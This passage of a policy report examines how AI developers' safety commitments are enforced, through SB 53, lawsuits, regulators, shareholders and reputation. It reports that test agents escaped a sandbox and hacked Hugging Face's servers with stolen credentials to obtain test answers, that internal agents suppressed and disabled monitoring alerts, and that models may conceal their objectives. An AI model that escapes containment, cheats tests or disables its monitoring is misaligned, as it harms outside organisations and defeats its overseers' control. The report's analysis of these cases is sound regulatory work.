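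OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project found no tiers in any of the three system cards. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53, and pointed to its investment in evaluations and its published findings. It also said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the new framework described how its practices matched particular legal requirements.

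That answer covers some of the gap. OpenAI did assess GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under the Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level, so readers of the system card would have known that Astra posed a serious risk. But the Preparedness Framework has no category for loss of control, so the old ratings can't replace the missing tier for that risk. The omission is awkward for OpenAI because its agents had escaped from a test in July.

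OpenAI may have assigned the tiers without publishing them, which would have followed that part of its framework. But SB 53 separately requires a summary of the assessments and their results with each new frontier model. That duty covers only catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The law lists help with weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks and a model evading its developer's control as possible causes. Harmful manipulation is not listed, so OpenAI has a better case for leaving that tier out.

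On the facts reported, this looks like the clearest breach of SB 53 that anyone has alleged. Outsiders can check it without access to the company, and it doesn't depend on what a model can do. If a court counted every missing tier in all three releases as a violation, the maximum penalty for the twelve violations would be $12 million. The attorney general has not announced any action on this complaint either, though less than three months have passed.

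### The attack on Hugging Face

California's one lawsuit over the safety of OpenAI's testing concerns a July 2026 test of experimental models' hacking skills. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, a computing environment that is supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agents got out and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to reach the servers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

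Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), citing the state's filing, reports that about 700 agents took part in an intrusion that lasted roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face's investigation indicated that the agents were trying to get the answers to the cybersecurity test. They accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July and acknowledged in a report on 26 August that the models had also compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

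California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in September. He served a subpoena on 30 September and continued to monitor the wider industry's compliance with state law, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI on 16 November.

Much of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misleadingly told the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, in sandboxes strong enough to hold them. The state alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed the safeguards of its public models when it experimented, and that for weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. By its own account, OpenAI learned of the attack only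 when Hugging Face told it days later.

The state also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which is the kind of conduct SB 53 was meant to cover. The state describes similar attacks on code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases holding health information. No court has yet tested these allegations.

According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The difference doesn't prove deception, because many of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial and no law clearly required OpenAI to publish them. Still, OpenAI assures the public that its oversight is constant, so it is reasonable to ask why it left out most of the incidents.

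OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit seemed to single the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. OpenAI said in a statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) that it had published a technical report and an independent one it had commissioned, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It also said it had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to do so.

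The point about other laboratories is partly fair, since Anthropic's models also broke into real systems during tests. This is relevant to whether OpenAI was unusually careless, but it is a weaker answer to the charge of deception, which depends on what OpenAI told people about its own testing. The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI cooperated. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

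### Why California used older laws

The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance statute, not SB 53, and the remedies that Xinhua and Smalley list do not include the $1 million penalty. Only the attorney general can seek that penalty, and he has announced no other such case, so California does not appear to have sought any SB 53 penalties by early December 2026.

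Part of the explanation is that SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the attack. State officials said the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Most of the law's categories of critical safety incident require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, and exposing five datasets falls far short of that. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, says the state should have kept his earlier, broader bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

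One category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, even if no harm results. The deception must materially raise catastrophic risk and occur outside a test designed to provoke it. Boone notes that in early October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. That sounds closer to the definition than the July attack does. But outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI filed a report, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law and the state will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027.

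The reporting threshold can't be the whole explanation, because a company can breach its framework without causing a reportable incident. The available remedies probably mattered too. SB 53 provides only for a fine, whereas Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it tests models, which the older laws allow. He also seeks the return of improperly obtained money and the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations.

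The Unfair Competition Law is also broader. It prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, so the state can challenge a misleading statement about sandboxes without tying it to catastrophic risk or to a particular line in a framework. Because "unlawful" practices include breaches of other statutes, California could also use a breach of SB 53 as part of an unfair competition case, and SB 53 expressly leaves other remedies in place.

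The nuisance claim is less certain to succeed. A public nuisance interferes with rights shared by a community or a large number of people, and familiar examples include pollution and blocked roads. OpenAI can argue that its agents harmed a few identifiable organisations, which could sue for themselves. The state argues that any product or service that depends on a computer or an internet connection could be at risk next time, so the public is in danger even if the first incident harmed only a few organisations. If a court accepts this argument, states could use nuisance law to act against unsafe testing before it causes a disaster.

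### What the lawsuit could cost

The Unfair Competition Law's penalty of $2,500 per violation for each defendant looks even weaker than SB 53's. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the penalties would total $400,000.

In cases about misleading the public, however, courts can count violations by the number of communications or the number of people they reached. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, under this law and a related one on false advertising. The penalty was $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. OpenAI's safety statements may have reached far more than 240,000 people, though the state would have to persuade a judge that reading a safety page is comparable to relying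 on a brochure about surgery.

In theory, the request for OpenAI's profits matters more than either penalty, because an order to surrender the gain from a breach removes the reason for committing it, however rich the company is. But the profit from careless testing would be very hard to calculate. OpenAI did not sell the experimental models while testing them, and nobody can say how much sooner a later product came out because the company skipped precautions.

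A court order to change its practices might therefore be the most expensive outcome for OpenAI. If a judge required stronger isolation and monitoring before any further tests of dangerous capabilities, OpenAI could lose weeks on each model while its rivals carried on, and that delay could easily cost more than a fine. The order would also make later breaches easier to punish, because the state would only have to show that OpenAI had disobeyed the order.

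At least eight other states had already sued OpenAI under consumer protection and similar laws, alleging that ChatGPT harms children and deceives adults with dangerous advice, Boone reports. Those cases concern what the product does to its users, so they add more legal risk to releasing a harmful product than to breaking a safety framework.

### The federal investigation

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is also using a general law. In mid-October, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency had confirmed subpoenas to both companies in an investigation it began that summer. The FTC reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reported that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives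 later that month, and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

The FTC enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive practices, and a published safety commitment can count as a claim to consumers under that ban. It can therefore act on promises that no AI law covers, including those companies made to the White House in 2023. But the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception under the general ban. It typically obtains an order against the company, often by agreement, and can seek fines if the company violates that order. This makes the threat much greater for a company already under an order.

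An investigation burdens a company even if it ends without a penalty. Anthropic has warned that the FTC's investigation could bring significant expense and force changes in how it designs its models. Companies face these burdens whether or not they have done anything wrong, so the burdens deter breaches only if investigators mainly target companies that have probably committed one. The FTC has asked several companies for material, which may mean that it is still finding out whether any of them committed a breach.

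### Europe's dispute over testing

On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents got out of test environments and broke into other systems. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

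Some lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't apply to the attack on Hugging Face. The Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before its provider puts it on the market, and OpenAI was testing the experimental models that carried out the attack. On this reading, the Commission can't regulate experiments on a model before it goes on the market, even if they cause serious harm.

The exemption has an exception for testing in real-world conditions, which seems to have been written for planned trials outside a laboratory. OpenAI's agents did operate in the real world, spending days inside another company's servers, but OpenAI had meant to contain them. An accidental escape therefore fits neither the exemption nor the exception well. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that the agents ran on a version of a model already on sale, or that the escape revealed a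 risk OpenAI should have managed in its commercial models.

Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident but may not require reports of future incidents. If that is right, the duty depended on details of this attack, and OpenAI had to report it under EU law but not under California law, even though the company is based in California.

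The dispute matters because the EU's law is the only one of these AI laws with a fine large enough that it could outweigh the gain from a breach. If the research exemption covers internal testing, that fine won't apply to the stage at which the 2026 escapes happened. Companies would still have to manage the risks of the models they sell, but they would have less to fear from the EU over how they handle a model in the months before its release, when they are most likely to be working without their usual safeguards.

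### How certain and how swift

California moved quickly once it decided to act. Bonta sued 118 days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack and about two months after he announced the investigation. A judgment could take years, and a company will give less weight to a penalty that far away, but the lawsuit has already brought bad publicity and legal bills.

By contrast, neither of the two complaints under SB 53 has led to visible enforcement. In both, outsiders spotted the alleged breach in documents that OpenAI had published, and in February they did so within days. The process seems to have failed at the point where an official has to decide to bring a case, so more inspectors or watchdogs would not have changed the outcome.

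The attorney general may have good reasons for this. His office has many other laws to enforce, and Cease and colleagues report that in November 2025 it was still only planning to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". A case about missing risk tiers could take as much work as one about a cyberattack and win a few million dollars at most. A low maximum fine can therefore make punishment less certain as well as less severe, because cases are less worth bringing. Since investigations are confidential, he may yet act on either complaint.

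For now, a developer watching California would probably conclude that a spectacular incident leads to a lawsuit, while a documentation lapse leads only to a news story. Beccaria's advice to punish small offences publicly supports penalising documentation lapses too, as does the research on inspections, which applies best to routine breaches. The missing tiers would make a good first case, because the facts are public and a ruling would show every developer that the state reads these documents and expects companies to follow them.

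The pressure may already have had some effect. In August 2026, a month after the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company may have been shaken by what its models did, hoped to appear responsible before regulators intervened, or been content with a rule that would also bind its competitors. But asking for a stricter law is easier than following the existing one, and three weeks later the Midas Project filed its complaint about the missing tiers.

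### Whether Washington could override the states

American enforcement also depends on federal politics, because Congress can override, or pre-empt, state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a single, light national framework and directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs an act of Congress or a victory in court to displace SB 53.

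State legislators have not been deterred, and New York and Illinois have both followed California. In November 2026 Ziosi still described SB 53 as a working law that a federal government facing similar questions could learn from. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for federal regulation in September, on the day Forlini reported the second complaint. A federal law could be stricter than SB 53 or replace it with little more than self-regulation, so we can't tell which a company wants from its call for federal rules alone.

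The threat of federal pre-emption weakens deterrence even if Congress never acts. A company that expects SB 53 to be overridden within a few years has less reason to build its procedures around the law, and can hope that a slow case against it will not finish before then. Laws against deception and nuisance are less exposed, since a federal AI statute might override state AI laws but leave a state's general consumer protection law in place. California's lawsuit could therefore survive even if SB 53 did not, but it would protect the public only from misleading promises, and a company can avoid that liability by promising less.

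## Private lawsuits by injured people, customers and shareholders

Private plaintiffs can go to court even if the attorney general takes no action over a breach. Injured people want compensation, and their lawyers often work for a share of it, so they may pursue cases that a busy public office would not. But only the state can seek penalties under SB 53, and American law seldom lets anyone sue a company just because it broke a promise to the public.

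### What a plaintiff has to show

A contract requires an exchange, so someone who reads a safety framework on a company's website, having given nothing in return, has no contract to enforce. Courts sometimes enforce a one-sided promise if a person reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result, but few people change their plans because an AI company said it would run a test. A large business customer, however, can insist on writing the framework into its own contract, and could then sue if the company skipped a test.

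People without a contract usually have to prove negligence. They must show that the company owed them reasonable care and failed to provide it, that this failure caused their injury, and that the law compensates that kind of injury. If a company skips a test and no accident results, nobody has a claim. Even after an accident, the plaintiff has to show that the test would probably have revealed the problem and that the company would have acted on the result.

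Federal courts are particularly strict about what counts as an injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly flagged thousands of people as possible terrorists. The Supreme Court let those whose files the bureau had sent to lenders claim damages, but turned away about 6,300 others because nobody outside the bureau had seen their files. A company that skips a safety test without causing harm is in much the same position as the bureau was with those 6,300 people.

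A company's broken safety commitment can be useful evidence in a lawsuit by someone who was injured. The California Supreme Court held in 1968 that a police force's own rules on emergency driving could help a jury decide whether an officer had been negligent. A jury could use a safety framework in the same way, though a company can depart from its own rules without being negligent. California also presumes negligence when a defendant violates a statute meant to prevent the kind of injury that occurred. A plaintiff might therefore rely on a violation of SB 53, but probably only after the kind of catastrophe that law is meant to prevent.

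A company can avoid deception claims by promising less, but promising less is a poor defence to a negligence claim. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for sailing into a storm without working radios, even though most tugs did not carry them. An AI company that never promised to test for a known danger could likewise be held liable for failing to test for it.

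### Families against OpenAI

The best-known injury case is *Raine v. OpenAI*. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam killed himself. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also say OpenAI compressed safety testing of its GPT-4o model into about a week to launch ahead of Google, and later loosened its rules for conversations about self-harm.

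OpenAI denied responsibility that November. It said that Adam had got around its safeguards and broken its terms of use, and that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

The allegation about testing makes *Raine* closer to a dispute over safety commitments than most chatbot cases are. The family must prove that a careful company would have tested for longer and that this would have made a difference, but needn't prove that OpenAI broke a promise. A written promise to test thoroughly would make it easier to prove that a careful company would have tested for longer, but would do little to prove that longer testing would have made a difference.

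A Florida case got further in court. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the Character.AI chatbot app, and Google in 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed. The judge treated the app as a product, so the ordinary law on defective products could apply, and declined at that stage to protect the chatbot's output as free speech. In January 2026, before any appeal court had reviewed the ruling, the companies agreed to settle this case and several like it. The terms are undisclosed, so other developers cannot tell what the settlement cost.

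Plaintiffs keep filing new cases. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes five private complaints from one week in October, alongside the eight state lawsuits. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents families, announced three negligence suits that week, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

Later that month the parents of Bowen Wan, a Chinese woman with epilepsy, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for coming off the drug that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) adds that they are also suing Sam Altman, and that no court has yet tested the claim that the schedule contributed to her death.

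No jury appears to have reached a verdict in *Raine* or any similar case against OpenAI by early December 2026. The plaintiffs do not have to show that OpenAI breached a safety framework, so a win would mostly punish the company for unsafe consumer products. A win could still help plaintiffs in a later case about a frontier risk, by settling whether a model is a product and how far a company can blame the user. Lawsuits also let plaintiffs demand internal documents and question staff under oath, which most outside evaluators cannot do.

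Injured people in the European Union will soon find it easier to sue. From 9 December 2026, member states must apply a new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and makes its maker liable for defects without proof of carelessness. Courts must presume that a product was defective if it did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm. Lawyers will no doubt argue over whether the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models count as such requirements.

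### Customers and sales talk

Customers who suffered no physical harm can sue for deception, but they have to show that a false statement influenced them and cost them money. The California Supreme Court made this fairly easy to show in 2011, when it let buyers of locks falsely labelled "Made in U.S.A." sue because they would not otherwise have bought them. A subscriber who chose Grok because of xAI's published limit on lying could try the same argument. There are probably very few such subscribers, and each has lost only the price of a subscription.

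Customers can sue more easily over a product they paid extra for than over a broken safety commitment. Law360's *Anthropic Lied About Pricier Plans, Claude Max Users Say* reports that in June 2026, Anthropic customers brought a proposed class action alleging that its more expensive Claude Max plans offered far less than the advertised five and 20 times the usage of a cheaper plan. Every buyer of those plans saw the advertised figure and paid extra for it, whereas few customers will have read a safety framework, let alone paid extra for one.

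Companies can also argue that a statement was puffery, the legal term for a boast so vague that no reasonable buyer would rely on it. "We care deeply about safety" is puffery, while xAI's numerical limit on lying is too specific to qualify. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) fell in between. Its "public commitment" not to train or deploy dangerous models without safeguards is hard to dismiss as a boast, but the safeguards only had to keep risks "below acceptable levels", a vague standard.

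Breaking even a precise promise is fraud only if the company never intended to keep it, and a company can nearly always say that circumstances changed. A false statement about the past is much easier to challenge, so plaintiffs would have a better case if a company's system card described a test that nobody ran than if the company had promised a test in its safety framework and not run it. OpenAI's consumer terms also send most disputes to individual arbitration, and a subscription fee is rarely worth arbitrating over.

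### What changed when Anthropic listed its shares

Shareholders have much more money at stake than subscribers. On 19 November 2026, Anthropic sold 980 million shares to the public at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers in such offerings recover losses if the registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares, contained an important false statement or a misleading omission. They do not have to prove the company meant to deceive anyone, and usually do not have to show they read the document.

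Suppose a registration statement like Anthropic's misdescribed how the company followed its safety policy, and the share price fell to $70 because the truth came out. Buyers could claim up to $13 a share, or about $12.7 billion if they owned all 980 million shares. Such cases usually settle for a small fraction of the claimed losses, but even 5% would be about $640 million, or 640 times SB 53's maximum fine for a violation.

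Several things would reduce that figure. The company can avoid paying for any part of the fall that had another cause, and buyers must trace their shares to the offering, which gets harder as other shares come onto the market. Current shareholders also bear the cost of a settlement, so plaintiffs who still own shares would be partly compensating themselves.

The risk factors in Anthropic's IPO filing run to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's (Mills 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). They include warnings about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and about models that conceal their objectives (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The company also concedes that its ability to measure its models' alignment "may decline".

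Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the filing still plays down the danger a good deal, mentions existential risk only briefly, and is written to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. That is a fair criticism of the tone, but it would make a weak lawsuit, because investors who were warned about human extinction will struggle to claim that the company failed to warn them about a smaller disaster. Long warnings protect the company from its shareholders but do nothing for everyone else who bears the risk. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, wants a second prospectus for those people.

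A warning protects a company less if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2021, a federal appeals court allowed a claim on that basis against Google's parent, Alphabet, over a software flaw that had exposed users' data. Anthropic's filings came close to raising the same issue. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that an amendment of 2 November added a warning that Anthropic "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Eight days later, after METR's November review, the company told investors that it had met that definition.

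Buyers therefore had the stronger statement nine days before the sale. This sequence suggests that liability to investors can make a company state plainly how far it complies with its own safety policy, although METR's review may have prompted the last change.

Securities law punishes misleading statements, not the conduct they describe. A company that told investors it planned to skip its promised tests would not be liable under Section 11 for skipping them, and some investors might welcome the faster release. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises investors to find out whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target.

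Outside shareholders cannot vote out Anthropic's management. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders holds 50.1% of the ordinary vote, and a separate trust can choose a majority of the board. But Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Delaware law lets holders of $2 million of stock in a listed company of this type sue to enforce that duty, but the wider public cannot. Even when shareholders sue, judges will accept almost any informed decision by directors with no personal stake in it.

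Shareholders have won money over safety claims before. In 2010 an explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Investors sued over what Massey had told them about its safety record, under rules that, unlike Section 11, require proof of intent or recklessness. The company that had bought Massey agreed to pay $265 million. The suit depended on a disaster and a fall in the share price, so investors would have had no such case if the mine had been unsafe but had not exploded.

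Nobody appears to have sued over Anthropic's offering by early December. A lawsuit would be premature anyway, because Section 11 compensates only losses below the offer price, and Fortune reported that the shares stood about 45% above that price on 4 December.

### A company that cannot pay for what it breaks

Frontier developers can easily afford an ordinary injury claim. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's money on hand at $131 billion even before the offering. But a catastrophe could cause more harm than a developer can pay for. Steven Shavell explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) how this weakens deterrence. A company cannot lose more than it has, so it treats any larger harm as if it would lose only that amount. It then takes too little care and does too much of the dangerous activity.

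The Associated Press valued Anthropic at roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading. Suppose a company worth that much could cause a catastrophe costing $10 trillion, and a $50 million precaution would cut the chance from three in 100,000 to two in 100,000. The precaution would save society $100 million on average. If the company has to pay for any catastrophe it causes, even when it was careful, the precaution reduces its expected loss by only $17.5 million, because it can't lose more than it is worth. The company therefore won't spend the $50 million.

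Shavell found that a negligence rule works better when the possible harm exceeds what a company owns, because a company that takes proper care owes nothing even if the catastrophe happens. Without the precaution, the company in the example has a three in 100,000 chance of losing its $1.75 trillion, an expected loss of $52.5 million. The precaution costs $50 million and removes that expected loss, so the company takes it. A clear public safety standard could therefore help even when the possible harm far exceeds a developer's assets. However, a developer worth $500 billion would reduce its expected loss by only $15 million, so it would still skip the precaution.

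The calculation also assumes that somebody will sue afterwards. In the worst scenarios that worry AI researchers, most potential plaintiffs are dead and courts no longer function. In milder ones, terrorists may have used several companies' models, so each company can blame the others and the terrorists. Lawsuits that can happen only after a catastrophe are a weak deterrent, so the threat of being sued has to influence companies through smaller accidents that happen first.

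### Damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a way to use lawsuits over those smaller accidents. When an AI system causes a harm that a court can compensate, and the same failure could have led to a catastrophe that no company could pay for, the court could add punitive damages for the catastrophe that didn't happen. The proposal adapts the rule that damages should equal harm divided by the probability of liability, because a company would escape liability for the worst outcome if it were bankrupt or its victims were dead.

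Suppose a release has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $10 million. It also has a 1% chance of causing a smaller accident, with the same cause, that does $20 million of damage. Weil's approach would set punitive damages for the smaller accident at $10 million divided by 1%, or $1 billion. The company would then expect to pay $10.2 million, including compensation.

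Now suppose a $3 million precaution would halve both risks. It would save the company $5.1 million on average, more than it costs, so the company would take it. If the company owed only ordinary compensation, the precaution would save it $100,000 on average, and the company would go ahead without it.

The size of the punitive award depends heavily on the chance of catastrophe, which nobody knows. If it were one in 100 million, the award would fall to $10 million, and experts' estimates of AI risk differ by more than that factor. Weil can fairly reply that regulators have to make the same guess when they decide how much precaution to require. But a regulator can hire specialists and revise its rules, while a jury guesses once, about a single accident.

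The constitutional obstacle may be more serious. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down punitive damages of $145 million on top of $1 million in compensation, and said that few awards above nine times the compensation would be acceptable. In the example, that would limit punitive damages to $180 million. The precaution would then save the company only $1 million, so the company would not spend $3 million on it. Four years later, in *Philip Morris v. Williams*, the Court also barred juries from punishing a defendant for harm to people outside the case, who would include nearly all the victims of a catastrophe. California also requires clear proof of malice, oppression or fraud before a jury can award punitive damages. Weil wants to drop any such requirement for AI, which would probably require legislation.

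The scheme also works only if small accidents share their causes with large ones. A developer could train its models to avoid embarrassing minor failures without making a catastrophe any less likely, and its expected damages would still fall. Nobody can sue over a near miss that causes no harm. Claude's false murder tip to the Philadelphia police would have won a plaintiff almost nothing in damages, however worrying the underlying failure.

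### What insurers will cover

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, which partly solves Shavell's problem. An insurer that must pay for a disaster has a reason to inspect the company and charge it more if its testing is careless. But if the insurer cannot observe how careful the company is, insurance may make the company less careful, because someone else pays.

Insurers have shown limited willingness to cover AI risks. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to about $300 million for emerging AI risks, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic had considered setting aside investors' money for claims. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, drafted a much broader exclusion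 for policies that protect directors and professionals.

A small specialist insurance market has emerged in this gap. Armilla and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company arrange cover for businesses whose AI tools make costly mistakes, with limits in the tens of millions of dollars. That may suit a firm whose chatbot misquotes prices, but it would be of little use in a catastrophe. Nolan quotes Anthropic's warning that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may lack the capacity to cover one.

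California does not let companies insure against punitive damages, on the principle that the wrongdoer should bear the punishment. Under Weil's proposal, most of the payment for a near miss would be punitive, so the state would have to change that rule before insurers could price the risk.

### Long odds and large sums

How likely a company is to face a private penalty depends on what the breach leads to. The chance is close to zero if the company files a report late or skips a test and no accident follows. If the breach contributes to a death, a lawsuit is likely, though the family may never learn about the breach. If the breach comes to light soon after a share offering and the share price collapses, a lawsuit is almost certain.

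Penalties can be very large. In September 2025 Anthropic, which had downloaded pirated books, agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. Copyright law allows fixed damages for each infringement, so the authors did not have to prove what each copy had cost them. A legislature could set similar fixed damages for broken safety commitments and let users or business customers claim them. That would make penalties both more likely and larger, at least in state courts that do not apply the federal rule on injury. It would also give companies another strong reason to keep their commitments vague.

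Private lawsuits are slow. Garcia's son died in February 2024, and the case settled almost two years later without a trial. But companies changed their products well before any court ordered them to pay damages. OpenAI announced parental controls for ChatGPT within about a week of the Raines' lawsuit and introduced them the following month. Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s in November 2025, while it was still fighting Garcia's case. Regulators and reporters were also pressing both companies at the time, so the changes can't be attributed to the lawsuits alone. The cases do show that a frontier developer will respond quickly when it faces a named victim, a sympathetic jury and bad publicity, but skipping a safety test usually leads to none of these.

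## Publicity, campaigns, boycotts and staff protest

The families who sued OpenAI and Character.AI also brought them months of bad press, which may have worried the companies as much as the lawsuits did. Bad publicity can arrive within days, without a court ruling. But it becomes a reputational penalty only when customers, staff, investors or suppliers treat the company worse because of it. Researchers have measured how often that happens in other industries and found that it depends heavily on who was harmed.

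### One press release and 210 inspections

In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace safety regulator, began sending press releases to local newspapers and trade magazines whenever an inspection led to a fine above a cutoff. The cutoff was $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the rest. The economist Matthew Johnson treated it as a natural experiment. A site fined $41,000 is probably much like a site fined $39,000, but OSHA was far more likely to publicise the first. Companies couldn't aim to stay just under the cutoff, because OSHA never announced it.

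*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) found that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release about a site's fine did. Violations at other sites in the same industry within five kilometres fell by 73%, whereas a typical inspection cuts later violations at the inspected site by 48%. The Sanford School of Public Policy reports that the press release's effect weakened with distance but was still visible 50 kilometres away, and that fewer workers were injured or killed.

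The total of 210 is large mainly because one press release reached so many workplaces. In a later talk, Johnson (2022) estimated that sites within 50 kilometres improved about 75% as much as if OSHA had inspected each one, which implies roughly 280 sites per press release. The figure of 210 is uncertain, since Johnson's 2017 draft gave a more conservative estimate of at least 40 inspections.

A frontier AI developer has perhaps eight serious rivals. If a press release about one developer made each rival improve 75% as much as an inspection would, it would be worth six inspections rather than 210. That would still be a large effect for a page of text, and it would cover the whole industry.

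Publicity also worked only where someone could act on it. Sites improved in areas with strong unions but not where unions were weak, according to the American Economic Association's summary, *Regulation by shaming* (2020). The most likely explanation is that workers used the publicity to demand safer conditions but could win them only where they had bargaining power. Customers sometimes acted too. Starbucks dropped a flavouring manufacturer a week after OSHA publicised its violations.

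AI researchers rarely belong to unions, but they have bargaining power because rivals compete hard to hire them. A bigger difference is that OSHA's press releases reported a government inspector's findings and a large fine, whereas when the Midas Project accuses a developer of breaking the law, the developer can deny it and readers have no official finding to go by.

### Cheated customers and harmed strangers

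Economists estimate the reputational penalty for misconduct from the fall in a company's market value when the news breaks. They subtract expected fines, damages and clean-up costs and, if the company falsified its accounts, the amount by which this had inflated its value. Whatever remains is the business that investors expect the company to lose because people no longer trust it.

In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) attributed about two-thirds of the total loss from false accounts to damaged reputation. This reputational loss was more than 7.5 times the legal penalties.

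The reputational penalty for pollution is close to nothing. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that polluters lost about as much market value as they had to pay in legal penalties. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) confirmed the result and found no significant reputational penalty in more recent cases either. It also found that average legal penalties had risen in dollars but shrunk relative to the value of the companies paying them.

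The two results are consistent if reputation mostly protects people who do business with the company. An investor who reads that a company lied in its accounts will demand a lower price for its shares, and a supplier will ask for payment up front. A family living downstream of a chemical plant may have no dealings with it and so no business to withdraw, while the plant's customers still get the chemicals they ordered.

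Many of the dangers that safety commitments address fall on people who are not the developer's customers. If a model helps a terrorist make a biological weapon, most of the victims will never have paid the developer anything. Businesses that use the model to write software have no commercial reason to drop it because the developer skipped a test of whether it could help build weapons, and they may even be glad to get the model a month sooner. They would react much more strongly if the model leaked their files or deleted their databases. Reputation should therefore protect customers' data better than it protects the public from a catastrophe.

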